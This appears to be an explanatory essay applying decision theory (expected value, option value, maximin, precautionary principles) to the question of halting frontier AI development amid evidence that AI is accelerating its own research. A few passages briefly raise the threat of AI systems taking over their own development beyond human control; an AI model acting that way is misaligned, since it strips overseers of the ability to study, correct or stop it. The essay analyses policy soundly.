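# When to Halt AI Acceleration if the Odds Are Unknown: Minimax Regret, Maximin and Other Robust Decision Rules

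## The decision to halt and what is not known about it

Maximin and minimax regret are rules for choosing an action when the likelihood of its possible outcomes is unknown. Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret means comparing each option with the best choice in hindsight, and choosing the one that could fall short by the least. Both rules date from the mid-twentieth century, and engineers and policy analysts have since added other methods for the same problem, including info-gap analysis and robust decision making.

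One decision that seems to fit the description is whether to stop developing the most capable AI systems if AI research begins to speed itself up. A government that acts too late may fail to prevent a catastrophe. If it acts on a false alarm, it gives up medical and economic benefits for nothing. The evidence is ambiguous, and people who follow it closely disagree widely about the odds.

### Takeoff and halt

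A *takeoff* is a period in which AI progress speeds itself up, because better systems do more of the research that yields still better systems. A *halt* is an enforced stop, temporary or indefinite, to work that advances the most capable AI systems. A company's own decision to pause does not count as a halt. One example is OpenAI's suspension of some training in 2026, mentioned in Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has argued that a laboratory pausing alone would only change who leads. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company wants a verifiable mechanism through which laboratories in several countries could slow down or pause together.

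In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He asks instead for a slowdown, with legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human help. A decision maker can account for his concerns about the downsides of a halt and whether it would hold when comparing a halt with other options, provided that some authority could order one at all.

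Two more terms describe mistakes in timing a halt. In a *false alarm*, signs of a dangerous takeoff appear but no such takeoff is under way. The *point of no return* is the date after which a halt no longer prevents the catastrophe. Nobody knows that date, so waiting for better evidence risks halting too late.

### The signs in November 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic graded its work on a scale from the research institute Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). Claude "leads" at AL4, where it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, the level at which Claude can do large portions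 of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5. Anthropic derived these shares from its own Slack messages and other internal records.

The share of work done by AI, however, does not measure the rate of progress. A laboratory could hand a quarter of its tasks to AI and advance no faster if those tasks had never held it up. Something similar has happened with code. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports, from the company's stock-market filing, that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of code contributions in September and that daily code volume per engineer was over 45 times its 2024 average. By then, The Next Web noted, human review of that code had become a constraint. Anthropic nonetheless describes in the filing a feedback loop in which each version of Claude helps build the next.

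Whether such a loop can sustain itself depends on its strength, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate that strength. They speak of *self-sustaining acceleration* when AI progress would go on accelerating even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing. Their test multiplies three responses around the loop:

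(return to research effort) × (response of research effort to AI capabilities) × (response of capabilities to better algorithms) > 1

Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 percent change in another. They set the first to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have each roughly tripled every year. They set the third to 6.5, based on the historical relation between computing power and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's measure of models' general ability. The second must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means a model one index point better than its predecessor would have to make research at least 15 percent more productive.

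Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers have more recently reported being four times as productive with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded, whereas 15 percent per point would have produced a more than ninefold gain. The economists think the fourfold figure is very probably too high, which would make the true gain per point even lower. But the 9 percent is an average over a period in which the gain per point was probably rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They also admit to having almost no direct evidence on the middle term, on which the verdict depends.

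METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, provides newer and more detailed evidence. A small team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. The assessment's main finding, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress in one. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI.

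That is a large effect if it is real. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own published estimates had been lower, with 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's number was higher because it counted models Anthropic had not yet released. The result is also rather sensitive to method, and the lowest estimate implies hardly any acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 once models from other laboratories are included.

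According to METR, the estimate could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. But further automation of research could push the pace above the estimate. METR saw no serious bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but Infobae reports that METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the work and has no confidence in this conclusion.

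Staff impressions do not settle the matter. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be unaided. This estimate is not directly comparable with the ninefold gain computed above, because the newer model presumably stands more than 16 points above the old one and the relevant gain would therefore be larger. METR also regards the polls as very weak evidence. In its May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already objected that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

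Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations anyway. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". Anthropic's safety policy set a threshold of "dramatic acceleration" in advance, but there is still no agreement on whether the company has crossed it. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the new findings show that it has, while McCandlish has promised a separate report on where Anthropic stands against the policy.

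The September and November findings are compatible. A laboratory that doubles its pace can stay at the new pace, which would not be a takeoff, or go on to double it again, and one year of data fits either course. Even if a takeoff were confirmed, whether it was dangerous would depend on whether people could keep control of the systems it produced. In the filing that Rai describes, Anthropic tells investors that building AI with AI could pose a considerable safety risk, which it expects to manage.

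### Forecasts of different events

Forecasts, which one might consult if the signs are ambiguous, vary widely and do not all concern the same event. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that full recursive self-improvement is possibly less than a year away, based on what he calls a naive extrapolation from METR's findings. OpenAI aims to have a model that can do AI research by March 2028. That date is a target, and the milestone is a lesser one because such a model might still work under human direction. Other forecasters give dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that outperforms humans at most tasks. AGI could arrive without a takeoff if research ran short of computing power.

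Expert opinion about when AGI will arrive has also swung back and forth. Rob Wiblin, an interviewer at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded a video on why so many experts expected AGI later than they had a year earlier, but the mood had reversed by the time he published it. He describes this in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, where he still finds four reasons why long timelines remain possible. Close observers have also misjudged the pace of research. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A surprise of this size is a reason to distrust narrow ranges, though a single one does not discredit a forecaster.

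Estimates of catastrophe are even harder to use. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, cites at second hand a survey in which a majority of AI experts gave a probability of 10 percent or more that advanced AI would cause human extinction or its functional equivalent. The estimate has no time limit and covers every route to extinction through AI, including those without a takeoff. Each expert presumably also assumed some level of precaution without stating it. The survey figure therefore cannot replace the one needed to decide on a halt, which is the probability, given the signs now visible, that a dangerous takeoff is under way and will end in catastrophe unless somebody stops it.

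The people closest to the decision also disagree widely about the risk. Amodei thinks that with the right choices the risks can become very small. thezvi expects that a takeoff as fast as the current trend suggests would probably kill everyone. President Trump, whose government would have to enforce any American halt, has dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax", as Ghaffary reports. Some of this disagreement is only apparent, since Amodei is describing a world that takes precautions and thezvi one that hurries. Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. Anyone setting up the decision therefore has to separate what the decision maker controls from what is already true of the world, or they will count the same danger twice.

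### Risk and deep uncertainty

The choice of a rule depends on a distinction drawn in 1921 by the economist Frank Knight, who separated measurable *risk* from true uncertainty. Sunstein (2024) restates it for regulators in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. Under risk, one can list the possible outcomes and attach a probability to each, such as one death per 100,000 people exposed. Under Knightian uncertainty, one can list the outcomes but cannot attach probabilities to them. *Bounded* uncertainty lies between the two, as when one knows only that the chance is, say, between 1 and 10 percent. The wider the band, the closer the case is to pure uncertainty. Ignorance, in which one cannot even list the outcomes, is worse than any of these.

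*Deep uncertainty* is a situation in which the parties do not know, or do not agree on, the probabilities or the model that links actions to outcomes. Economists often use the phrase as a synonym for Knight's uncertainty, but this definition is broader because it includes disagreement. If two experts are each confident in different probabilities, an official who must listen to both still faces deep uncertainty.

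People disagree about whether the odds of an AI catastrophe can be estimated. Anyone can name a number if pressed, and Tokson defends the numbers that experts give. An estimator can break the catastrophe into parts (someone builds AI of superhuman ability, it pursues goals at odds with ours, and humans, as the less capable species, die out), use precedents to estimate the probability of each part, and multiply the probabilities. Tokson's precedents include game-playing programs, misbehaving chatbots and invasive species. *AI Snake Oil*, the newsletter he argues against, holds that extinction through AI is too unlike any earlier event for history to guide an estimate.

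Tokson is right that the method yields an estimate, but a second careful person would not reproduce it, because the result depends heavily on which precedents one admits and how close one thinks they are. Sunstein borrows an example from the philosopher Jon Elster, in which a political scientist could state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would think of acting on the figure. He also names circumstances in which probabilities have little basis, such as a novel event or a system whose parts interact in ways nobody can predict. A takeoff would involve both. "Bounded uncertainty with a very wide band" is probably the fairest description of the case, and a band that wide can include some probabilities at which one should halt at once and others at which one should carry on.

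### Options, states and losses

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) uses a common setup from decision theory, in which a decision maker has a set of options *C* and a set of states *S*. A *state* is one complete way the world might be, as far as it matters to the decision. Exactly one state is true, and the decision maker does not know which. A *payoff* w(c, s) measures how well option *c* turns out in state *s*. Harms are easier to count as losses, where smaller is better, and the rest of the setup stays the same.

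In the three-option example, signs of a takeoff have appeared, and there are two possible states: the takeoff is dangerous, or the signs are a false alarm. The decision maker can halt now, prepare and wait (build the means to enforce a halt, and use them if the danger becomes plain), or continue. All the numbers are invented for illustration, on a scale where 0 is the best attainable result and 100 is the catastrophe.

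| Option | Loss if the takeoff is dangerous | Loss in a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Halt now | 20 | 20 |
| Prepare and wait | 35 | 4 |
| Continue | 100 | 0 |

Halting now carries a loss of 20 whether the takeoff is dangerous or the alarm is false, because society gives up or postpones benefits. It provides safety only if the takeoff is dangerous. Continuing carries no loss if the alarm is false but ends in catastrophe if the takeoff is dangerous.

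The loss of 35 for waiting when the takeoff is dangerous is the sum of two parts. The decision maker who waits eventually sees the danger and halts, which brings the halt's own loss of 20. By then, however, the point of no return may have passed. The example assumes a 15 percent chance that a late halt fails, with a loss of 100 if it does, which adds an expected loss of 15. In a false alarm no halt follows, and the only loss is 4, from the preparations. (In the dangerous state the 20 already covers them, on the assumption that an immediate halt would need the same machinery.) The example therefore treats one probability as known. A stricter treatment would leave that probability open as well and split the dangerous state in two, according to whether a late halt still works.

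Nearly every theorist accepts the test of dominance, which can be applied before any contested rule. One option *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. In symbols, where w(d, s) is the payoff of option *d* in state *s*, *d* dominates *c* if w(d, s) ≥ w(c, s) for every *s* and w(d, s) > w(c, s) for some *s*. Nobody has a reason to pick a dominated option, whatever the probabilities. Sunstein can use dominance to settle some cases under bounded uncertainty. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, it beats inaction wherever in that range the true benefits fall.

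In the three-option example, the test removes none of the options. Halting now is best if the takeoff is dangerous, and continuing is best in a false alarm, so neither can be dominated. Preparing and waiting is never the best option, but it loses less than halting in a false alarm (4 against 20) and less than continuing in a dangerous takeoff (35 against 100), so neither dominates it. The test would remove it only if a late halt failed at least 80 percent of the time. Its loss in a dangerous takeoff would then be at least 100, and continuing would do at least as well in both states.

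The result does depend on keeping both columns. Halting now dominates if the false alarm is removed, and continuing dominates if the dangerous takeoff is removed. Dominitz and Manski call a strong belief without a credible basis "incredible certitude", and describe people who hold opposite beliefs of this kind as having "dueling certitudes". Much of the public dispute over halting AI fits this description, with each side leaving out a state that the other takes for granted. When both states are considered, there is a case for each of the three options, and choosing among them requires either a probability or a rule that works without one.

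## Expected value as the standard of comparison

The *expected value* of an option is its average payoff, with each state weighted by its probability. When the payoffs are losses, the best option is the one with the lowest expected loss. Let p be the probability that the takeoff in the three-option example is dangerous, so that the probability of a false alarm is 1 − p. The expected losses are then:

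- Halt now: 20p + 20(1 − p) = 20
- Prepare and wait: 35p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 31p
- Continue: 100p

Continuing is better than waiting if 100p < 4 + 31p, which means p < 4/69, or about 5.8 percent. Waiting is better than halting if 4 + 31p < 20, which means p < 16/31, or about 51.6 percent. The decision maker should therefore continue if p is below 5.8 percent, prepare and wait if it is between 5.8 and 51.6 percent, and halt if it is higher.

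A halt requires better than even odds of danger, even though the catastrophe is five times as bad as the halt, because halting has to beat waiting as well as continuing. If halting and continuing were the only options, the dividing line would be 20 percent. But at 20 percent, waiting has an expected loss of only 10.2, about half that of either alternative.

The value of waiting depends on the assumed 15 percent chance that a late halt fails. If that chance is f, the loss from waiting in a dangerous takeoff is 20 + 100f, and halting becomes best above p = 16/(16 + 100f). The threshold drops to 35 percent if late halts fail 30 percent of the time, and to 24 percent if they fail half the time. Once f exceeds 64 percent, waiting is not the best option at any value of p, even where no other option dominates it. Two people who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about halting if they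 differ on how likely a late halt is to fail.

### The halt-date model

An authority can also choose when to halt. In the halt-date model, it lets development continue for T months before the halt, and it chooses T. Each month of continued development is worth 5, and passing the point of no return brings a loss of 100. These numbers are also invented. Nobody knows when the point of no return will come. For simplicity, the model assumes that the catastrophe happens at that point and that the monthly benefits end then.

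The *hazard*, h, is the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose one more month of development brings a benefit of 5 and a probability h of losing 100. Its expected gain is 5 − 100h, which is positive as long as h is below 5 percent. If the hazard is rising, every later month is a worse bet than the present one, so the decision maker should halt once the hazard exceeds 5 percent. They may be unable to tell whether the point of no return has already passed, but they can ignore that possibility because halting would then make no difference.

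The same rule follows from calculus. If S(t) is the probability that the point of no return has not passed by month t, the expected value of halting at T is

V(T) = ∫₀ᵀ 5S(t) dt − 100[1 − S(T)]

and its derivative is S(T)[5 − 100h(T)]. With a rising hazard, the term in brackets changes sign once, from positive to negative, so V is highest where h = 5 percent.

Suppose the hazard is 1 percent in the first month and rises by one percentage point each month. The first four months have a positive expected gain, and the fifth adds nothing. Halting after four months has an expected value of about 9.9 and a total risk of catastrophe of about 9.7 percent. Continuing for ten months has a slightly lower expected value than halting at the start.

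The limit depends only on the ratio of the two numbers, so if the loss from the catastrophe were 1,000 instead of 100, the limit would be 0.5 percent a month. The rule fails if the hazard is going to fall. A decision maker who faced a hazard of 6 percent this month and almost none for years afterwards should accept the risk, because the later benefits would outweigh the expected loss.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

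An economic model by Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which appeared in a journal in 2024, leads to nearly the same rule. Each year that AI runs, it raises consumption at a rate g and carries a constant risk δ of human extinction. Society should keep it running as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, expressed in years of average consumption. Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume around $40,000 a year, so v(c) is now about 6. In the halt-date model the hazard rises and the cost of the catastrophe stays the same. In Jones's model the hazard stays the same, but v(c) rises as people grow richer, so there too a time can come to stop.

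Jones assumes that AI would raise growth to 10 percent a year. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1 percent, AI should run until v(c) reaches 10. With logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, this takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the total risk of extinction reaches one in three. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the risk multiplied by v(c) is already 12 percent, which exceeds the growth rate, so society should stop at once. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up" and thinks the range of real uncertainty surely includes both.

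The answer also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists describe this with a coefficient γ, where 1 gives logarithmic utility and higher numbers mean faster diminishing returns. If γ is 2 and the yearly risk 1 percent, AI should run for only 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4 percent. In a second model, society takes the whole risk at once when it adopts AI, and Jones computes the highest risk worth taking:

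| γ | AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer life makes such a difference because its value does not diminish the way the value of extra consumption does. Jones points out that deaths avoided and deaths from extinction are measured in the same units. Someone who expects AI mainly to make people richer should therefore accept far less risk than someone who expects it to cure diseases.

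Jones's first model assumes no growth at all while AI is off, which makes AI look better by comparison. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) extends the model to allow 2 percent growth without AI, and in one case the optimal time to run AI falls from 37 years to 15. Houlden also examines a six-month pause that lowers the later yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, with AI-driven growth of 30 percent. The pause helps only if utility curves relatively little and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9 percent. In the other cases, the loss from delay outweighs the benefit of added safety.

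### Option value and irreversibility

In these models, society learns nothing about the danger while AI runs. If better evidence is coming, an option that leaves later choices open is worth more than its average payoff suggests. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed this in 1974 for irreversible projects such as building on a natural area. Even a decision maker who is indifferent to risk should sometimes postpone a project whose expected benefits exceed its costs, because nobody can undo it if later evidence is unfavorable. *Option value* is the value of being able to act on what one learns later.

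In the three-option example, when p is 20 percent, halting and continuing each have an expected loss of 20, and waiting has an expected loss of 10.2. Being able to respond to later evidence therefore reduces the expected loss by 9.8, after counting the loss from the preparations.

This argument can support either halting or continuing. A catastrophe is irreversible, so halting preserves the chance to stop in time. But a halt may also be hard to reverse, and delaying it keeps the benefits of AI within reach. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) warns that a temporary moratorium could harden into a permanent ban. He considers this more likely under a tightly enforced international agreement, because development could not then continue anywhere. He also fears that computing hardware and algorithms would keep improving during a pause, making progress more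 explosive afterward.

The probability of danger needed to justify a halt depends heavily on whether the halt can be lifted. Suppose the authority would end the halt soon after learning that the alarm was false, so that the loss in that state is 6 instead of 20. The expected loss from halting is then 6 + 14p, which is lower than the expected loss from waiting once p exceeds 2/17, or about 12 percent. The threshold was 51.6 percent when halting carried a loss of 20 in both a false alarm and a dangerous takeoff. People who want to make an early halt more attractive could therefore work on credible ways to end one.

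The prospect of learning can also favour taking more risk now. If late halts never failed, a decision maker who was sure to recognise the danger in time would do better to wait unless the danger was already certain. Larry Epstein worked out the general condition in 1980. Better information spreads out the beliefs one may later hold, making some more alarmed and others calmer. If the value of taking slightly more risk today is a concave function of those later beliefs, spreading them out lowers its average and one should take less risk now, whereas if it is convex, one should take more.

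Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich applied this in 2000 to a pollutant that builds up over time and may prove harmful. They found that expected scientific progress justifies cutting emissions early only if people's *prudence*, the strength of their motive to save against an uncertain future, is more than twice their aversion to risk. For the utility functions Jones uses, this holds only when γ is below 1, and he focuses on values of 1 and above. At those values, the prospect of learning is a reason for less caution, unless irreversibility outweighs it.

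*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman 2023; journal version 2024) models an economy with many sectors that can switch to a new technology, which grows faster than the old one but may lead to a disaster. If the disaster comes, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one. Because the damage may be irreversible and the risk becomes clearer with time, it is better to adopt the technology slowly, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage. This is true even though the planner in the model is risk-neutral.

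In their numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20 percent, and if one happens, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the affected sectors are then stuck with the technology, and the damage in a sector is one to five times its output. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability has fallen to about 8 percent. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, and nearly 60 years if it adds 1.8. Faster growth slows adoption because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, and because a short delay matters less when more of the value lies in the future.

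Two of the model's assumptions fit a takeoff badly. The first is that the planner learns at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. Much of the evidence about a takeoff comes from building and testing advanced systems, so a halt would cut some of it off. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning. The second assumption is that a disaster is visible when it strikes. In a takeoff, the point of no return might pass unnoticed, so a year without a visible disaster would be less reassuring than in the model.

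### Moving fast and pausing late

Bostrom's paper contains the most detailed expected-value treatment of AI timing, and the conclusions most favourable to speed. He counts only the interests of people now alive. In his simplest model, they have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence. If it succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

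(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. The bound depends heavily on the medical assumption. If success extended life expectancy only to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

This model compares launching now with never launching, but Bostrom's second model allows for delay. Each year of waiting carries a 2.5 percent risk of death from ordinary causes, while safety research reduces the launch risk by a fixed proportion. Waiting is worthwhile roughly as long as it reduces the launch risk by more than it adds in risk of ordinary death. If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19 percent. That takes eight months if the risk starts at 20 percent, and a little over nine years if it starts at 50 percent.

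In a further model, Bostrom supposes that safety research becomes much more productive once researchers can study a finished AGI, so the best pause comes late. In one scenario, risk falls at 70 percent a year for the first few months after AGI arrives, at 25 percent a year for the next year, and slowly after that. The best pause then lasts 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5 percent and 1.3 years if it is 20 percent. If society can also choose how fast to reach AGI, it is often best to hurry, because the most productive safety work starts only once AGI exists.

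He also adds safety tests, so the launch date depends on their results. Testing raises expected utility in all eight of his scenarios, but its effect on timing varies. In one scenario the average wait grows from 1.3 years to 3.2, and in another it shrinks from 6.3 years to 4.2.

The late pause is the most relevant of these results to the decision on a halt, and it depends on somebody still being able to stop at that stage. If AI systems took over their own development before people had time to study them, the point of no return could come before the planned pause, and hurrying would use up the time in which a halt could work.

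The main objection to Bostrom's analysis is that it leaves out future people. Extinction would prevent every later generation from existing, and their interests might justify much longer delays. Bostrom acknowledges this but leaves the question for later work. He notes that a 2003 paper of his showed that, when future people are counted, even very long delays could be best if they made extinction less likely.

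Another objection is that averaging over individuals hides the difference between many people dying and everyone dying. In the simplest model, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 97 percent of people, but hardly anyone would accept those certain deaths so that the rest could live longer. Jones admits that his own models share this feature, and that many people would instinctively support stricter limits on the risk of extinction.

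Critics can also question how much weight the models give to distant years of life. Bostrom remarks that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. Discounting future years at 3 percent changes some of his results greatly. With a 50 percent risk and safety progress of 1 percent a year, the best choice moves from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. Elsewhere he assumes that each added year of life is worth less than the one before, which usually lengthens the best wait too.

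Bostrom does not treat his models as policy advice. The 97 percent figure is a break-even point for life expectancy and offers little guidance on how much risk a government should accept. The case for a late pause is stronger because it rests mainly on the claim that safety researchers get more done with a finished system than without one. People who care about future generations can accept that claim and still want a much longer pause.

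### Acting on a probability that nobody can defend

The result of each of these calculations depends on the probability assigned to the danger. In the three-option example, an official who puts it at 3 percent should continue, one who puts it at 10 percent should prepare and wait, and one who puts it at 60 percent should halt. In Jones's first model, raising the yearly risk from 1 percent to 2 percent cuts the optimal period of AI use from 40 years to zero. Nobody can defend an estimate precise enough to rule out figures that would change the recommendation, which is the main reason to consider decision rules that don't require a probability.

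A good rule should respond to the odds, so sensitivity to them is not a fault in itself. Small errors near a threshold add little to the expected loss, because the two best options do about equally well there. Large errors can add much more. If the evidence supports a probability of 30 percent but the official continues because they believe it is 3 percent, their expected loss is 30, whereas waiting would have reduced it to 13.3.

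Bayesians, who hold that a rational person can assign a probability to any state, reply that a choice implies a range of probabilities even when the person choosing names none. Someone who halts in the three-option example acts as if the danger were at least 51.6 percent likely, and someone who continues acts as if it were at most 5.8 percent likely. Leonard Savage gave this argument its classic form in 1954, when he proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if they were maximising expected utility with some set of probabilities. Bayesians therefore prefer to state the probability openly, so that others can criticise it.

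The reply is correct, but a choice implies only a range of probabilities, and only for someone who accepts the losses in the table. A person who put the loss from the catastrophe at 250 instead of 100 would halt at a probability of about 30 percent. The implied probability also can't justify the choice. If an official halts and then infers that they must have thought the danger more likely than not, that inference comes from their own decision and gives them no new evidence about AI.

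There is also no neutral probability to start from. In his model of safety tests, Bostrom gives equal weight to seven possible levels of initial risk, from 1 to 99 percent, which average 50 percent. Someone who knew nothing about the risk could just as well give equal weight to only the three lowest levels (1, 5 and 20 percent), which average less than 9 percent.

People can sometimes agree on an action without agreeing on the odds. In the three-option example, everyone whose estimate lies between 5.8 and 51.6 percent should prepare and wait, so a person who says 10 percent and one who says 50 would make the same choice. Less drastic measures may have similarly wide support. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios it considers, even if future generations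 are given no weight. But if the defensible estimates run from 2 to 60 percent, each of the three options is best somewhere in that range. Expected value then gives no decision until someone picks a number or replaces the single probability with a *set of priors*, a range of probability assignments none of which can be ruled out.

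## Maximin: guarding against the worst case

Maximin needs no probabilities because it judges each option by its worst outcome alone. In the notation introduced above, it picks the option *c* with the largest value of

min w(c, s), taken over all states *s*

When outcomes are losses, maximin selects the option whose largest loss is smallest. The statistician Abraham Wald, who set out the theory in a 1950 book, treated a decision as a game against nature in which the decision maker moves first and nature then picks the most harmful state. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, the economist Harsanyi (1975) recalls that maximin and its relatives were the prevailing rules for decisions under uncertainty from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, before the Bayesian school displaced them.

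In the three-option example, the worst losses are 20 for halting now, 35 for preparing and waiting, and 100 for continuing, so the maximin choice is to halt now. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that maximin only requires the decision maker to rank the outcomes from better to worse. Two people who disagree about whether the catastrophe should count as a loss of 100 or 1,000 would therefore still make the same choice.

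But maximin also ignores how large the differences between losses are. Suppose a late halt failed only 0.1 percent of the time instead of 15 percent. The worst loss from waiting would then be 20.1, and halting would still be the maximin choice. That choice would add a loss of 16 in a false alarm to avoid an extra loss of 0.1 in a dangerous takeoff.

In the halt-date model, the maximin choice is to halt at once, which yields zero for certain. With any later date, the point of no return might come almost immediately, bringing a loss of 100 and almost no benefit. The choice would be the same if a month of development were worth 5,000 instead of 5, because the worst case would still leave almost no time for benefits to accrue. With the hazards assumed earlier, maximizing expected value meant halting after four months.

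Maximin allows a later halt only if the decision maker can rule out an early point of no return. If everyone agreed that it could not come within six months, the maximin choice would be to halt just before the six months were up, for a guaranteed gain of 30. The date therefore depends only on the most pessimistic forecast the decision maker considers possible.

Maximin cannot rank the halt dates if the point of no return may already have passed, because every date then has the same worst outcome, a loss of 100. An expected-value comparison can leave this possibility out, but maximin depends on it alone. One remedy is to break the tie by comparing the second-worst outcomes, then the third-worst, and so on, which again favors an immediate halt.

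### The argument from catastrophic stakes

Few people defend maximin as a rule for every decision. The philosopher John Rawls, who used it in his theory of justice, called it a rule of thumb for special circumstances and named three features that make it plausible. Stephen Gardiner turned these features into a rule for environmental policy in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). Under a *precautionary principle*, governments should act against a serious threat before the science is certain. The best-known version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, only rules out using a lack of full certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Under Gardiner's version, governments should choose by the worst case when conditions based on Rawls's three features hold.

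Sunstein reports the example Gardiner uses to introduce the idea. Option A leads either to $100 or to being shot, and option B leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. Someone who knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million might take A, but someone who had no idea of the odds would have good reason to take B, since the extra $50 matters so little compared with being shot.

Applied to a halt, the argument runs as follows:

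1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The decision maker cares relatively little about gains above the minimum that a halt guarantees.
3. Every option other than a halt has an unacceptable possible outcome.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.
5. When these four conditions hold, one should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome.
6. Therefore, one should halt.

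The evidence on takeoff only partly supports the premise about probabilities. "Bounded uncertainty with a very wide band" still implies some knowledge, and Sunstein thinks that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare in regulation. But worst-case reasoning may not need this premise. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes aversion to unknown odds from *risk avoidance*, the view that worse outcomes deserve extra attention even when the odds are known, and argues that risk avoidance is the better foundation for a precautionary principle. Someone who accepts risk avoidance can favour caution without denying that experts have usable estimates. However, risk avoidance does not require considering only the worst case, so it may not be enough to justify maximin.

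The premise about gains is the hardest to defend. Gardiner thinks it holds for climate change because the global economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Advocates of a halt can similarly argue that society would keep its existing AI systems and lose only further advances. But Jones and Bostrom expect much of AI's value, including longer lives, to come from those advances. Sunstein also warns that eliminating AI's worst-case scenarios would mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. In the three-option example, halting guarantees a loss of no more than 20, but waiting would save 16 of those 20 in a false alarm, which few people would call a small gain.

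One defense of the premise is that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them, a reading the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Aldred. This is easier to accept when the gains are money than when they are lives. If a halt delays cures, some people will die who would otherwise have lived, and it is hard to see why their deaths should count for nothing against those in a catastrophe.

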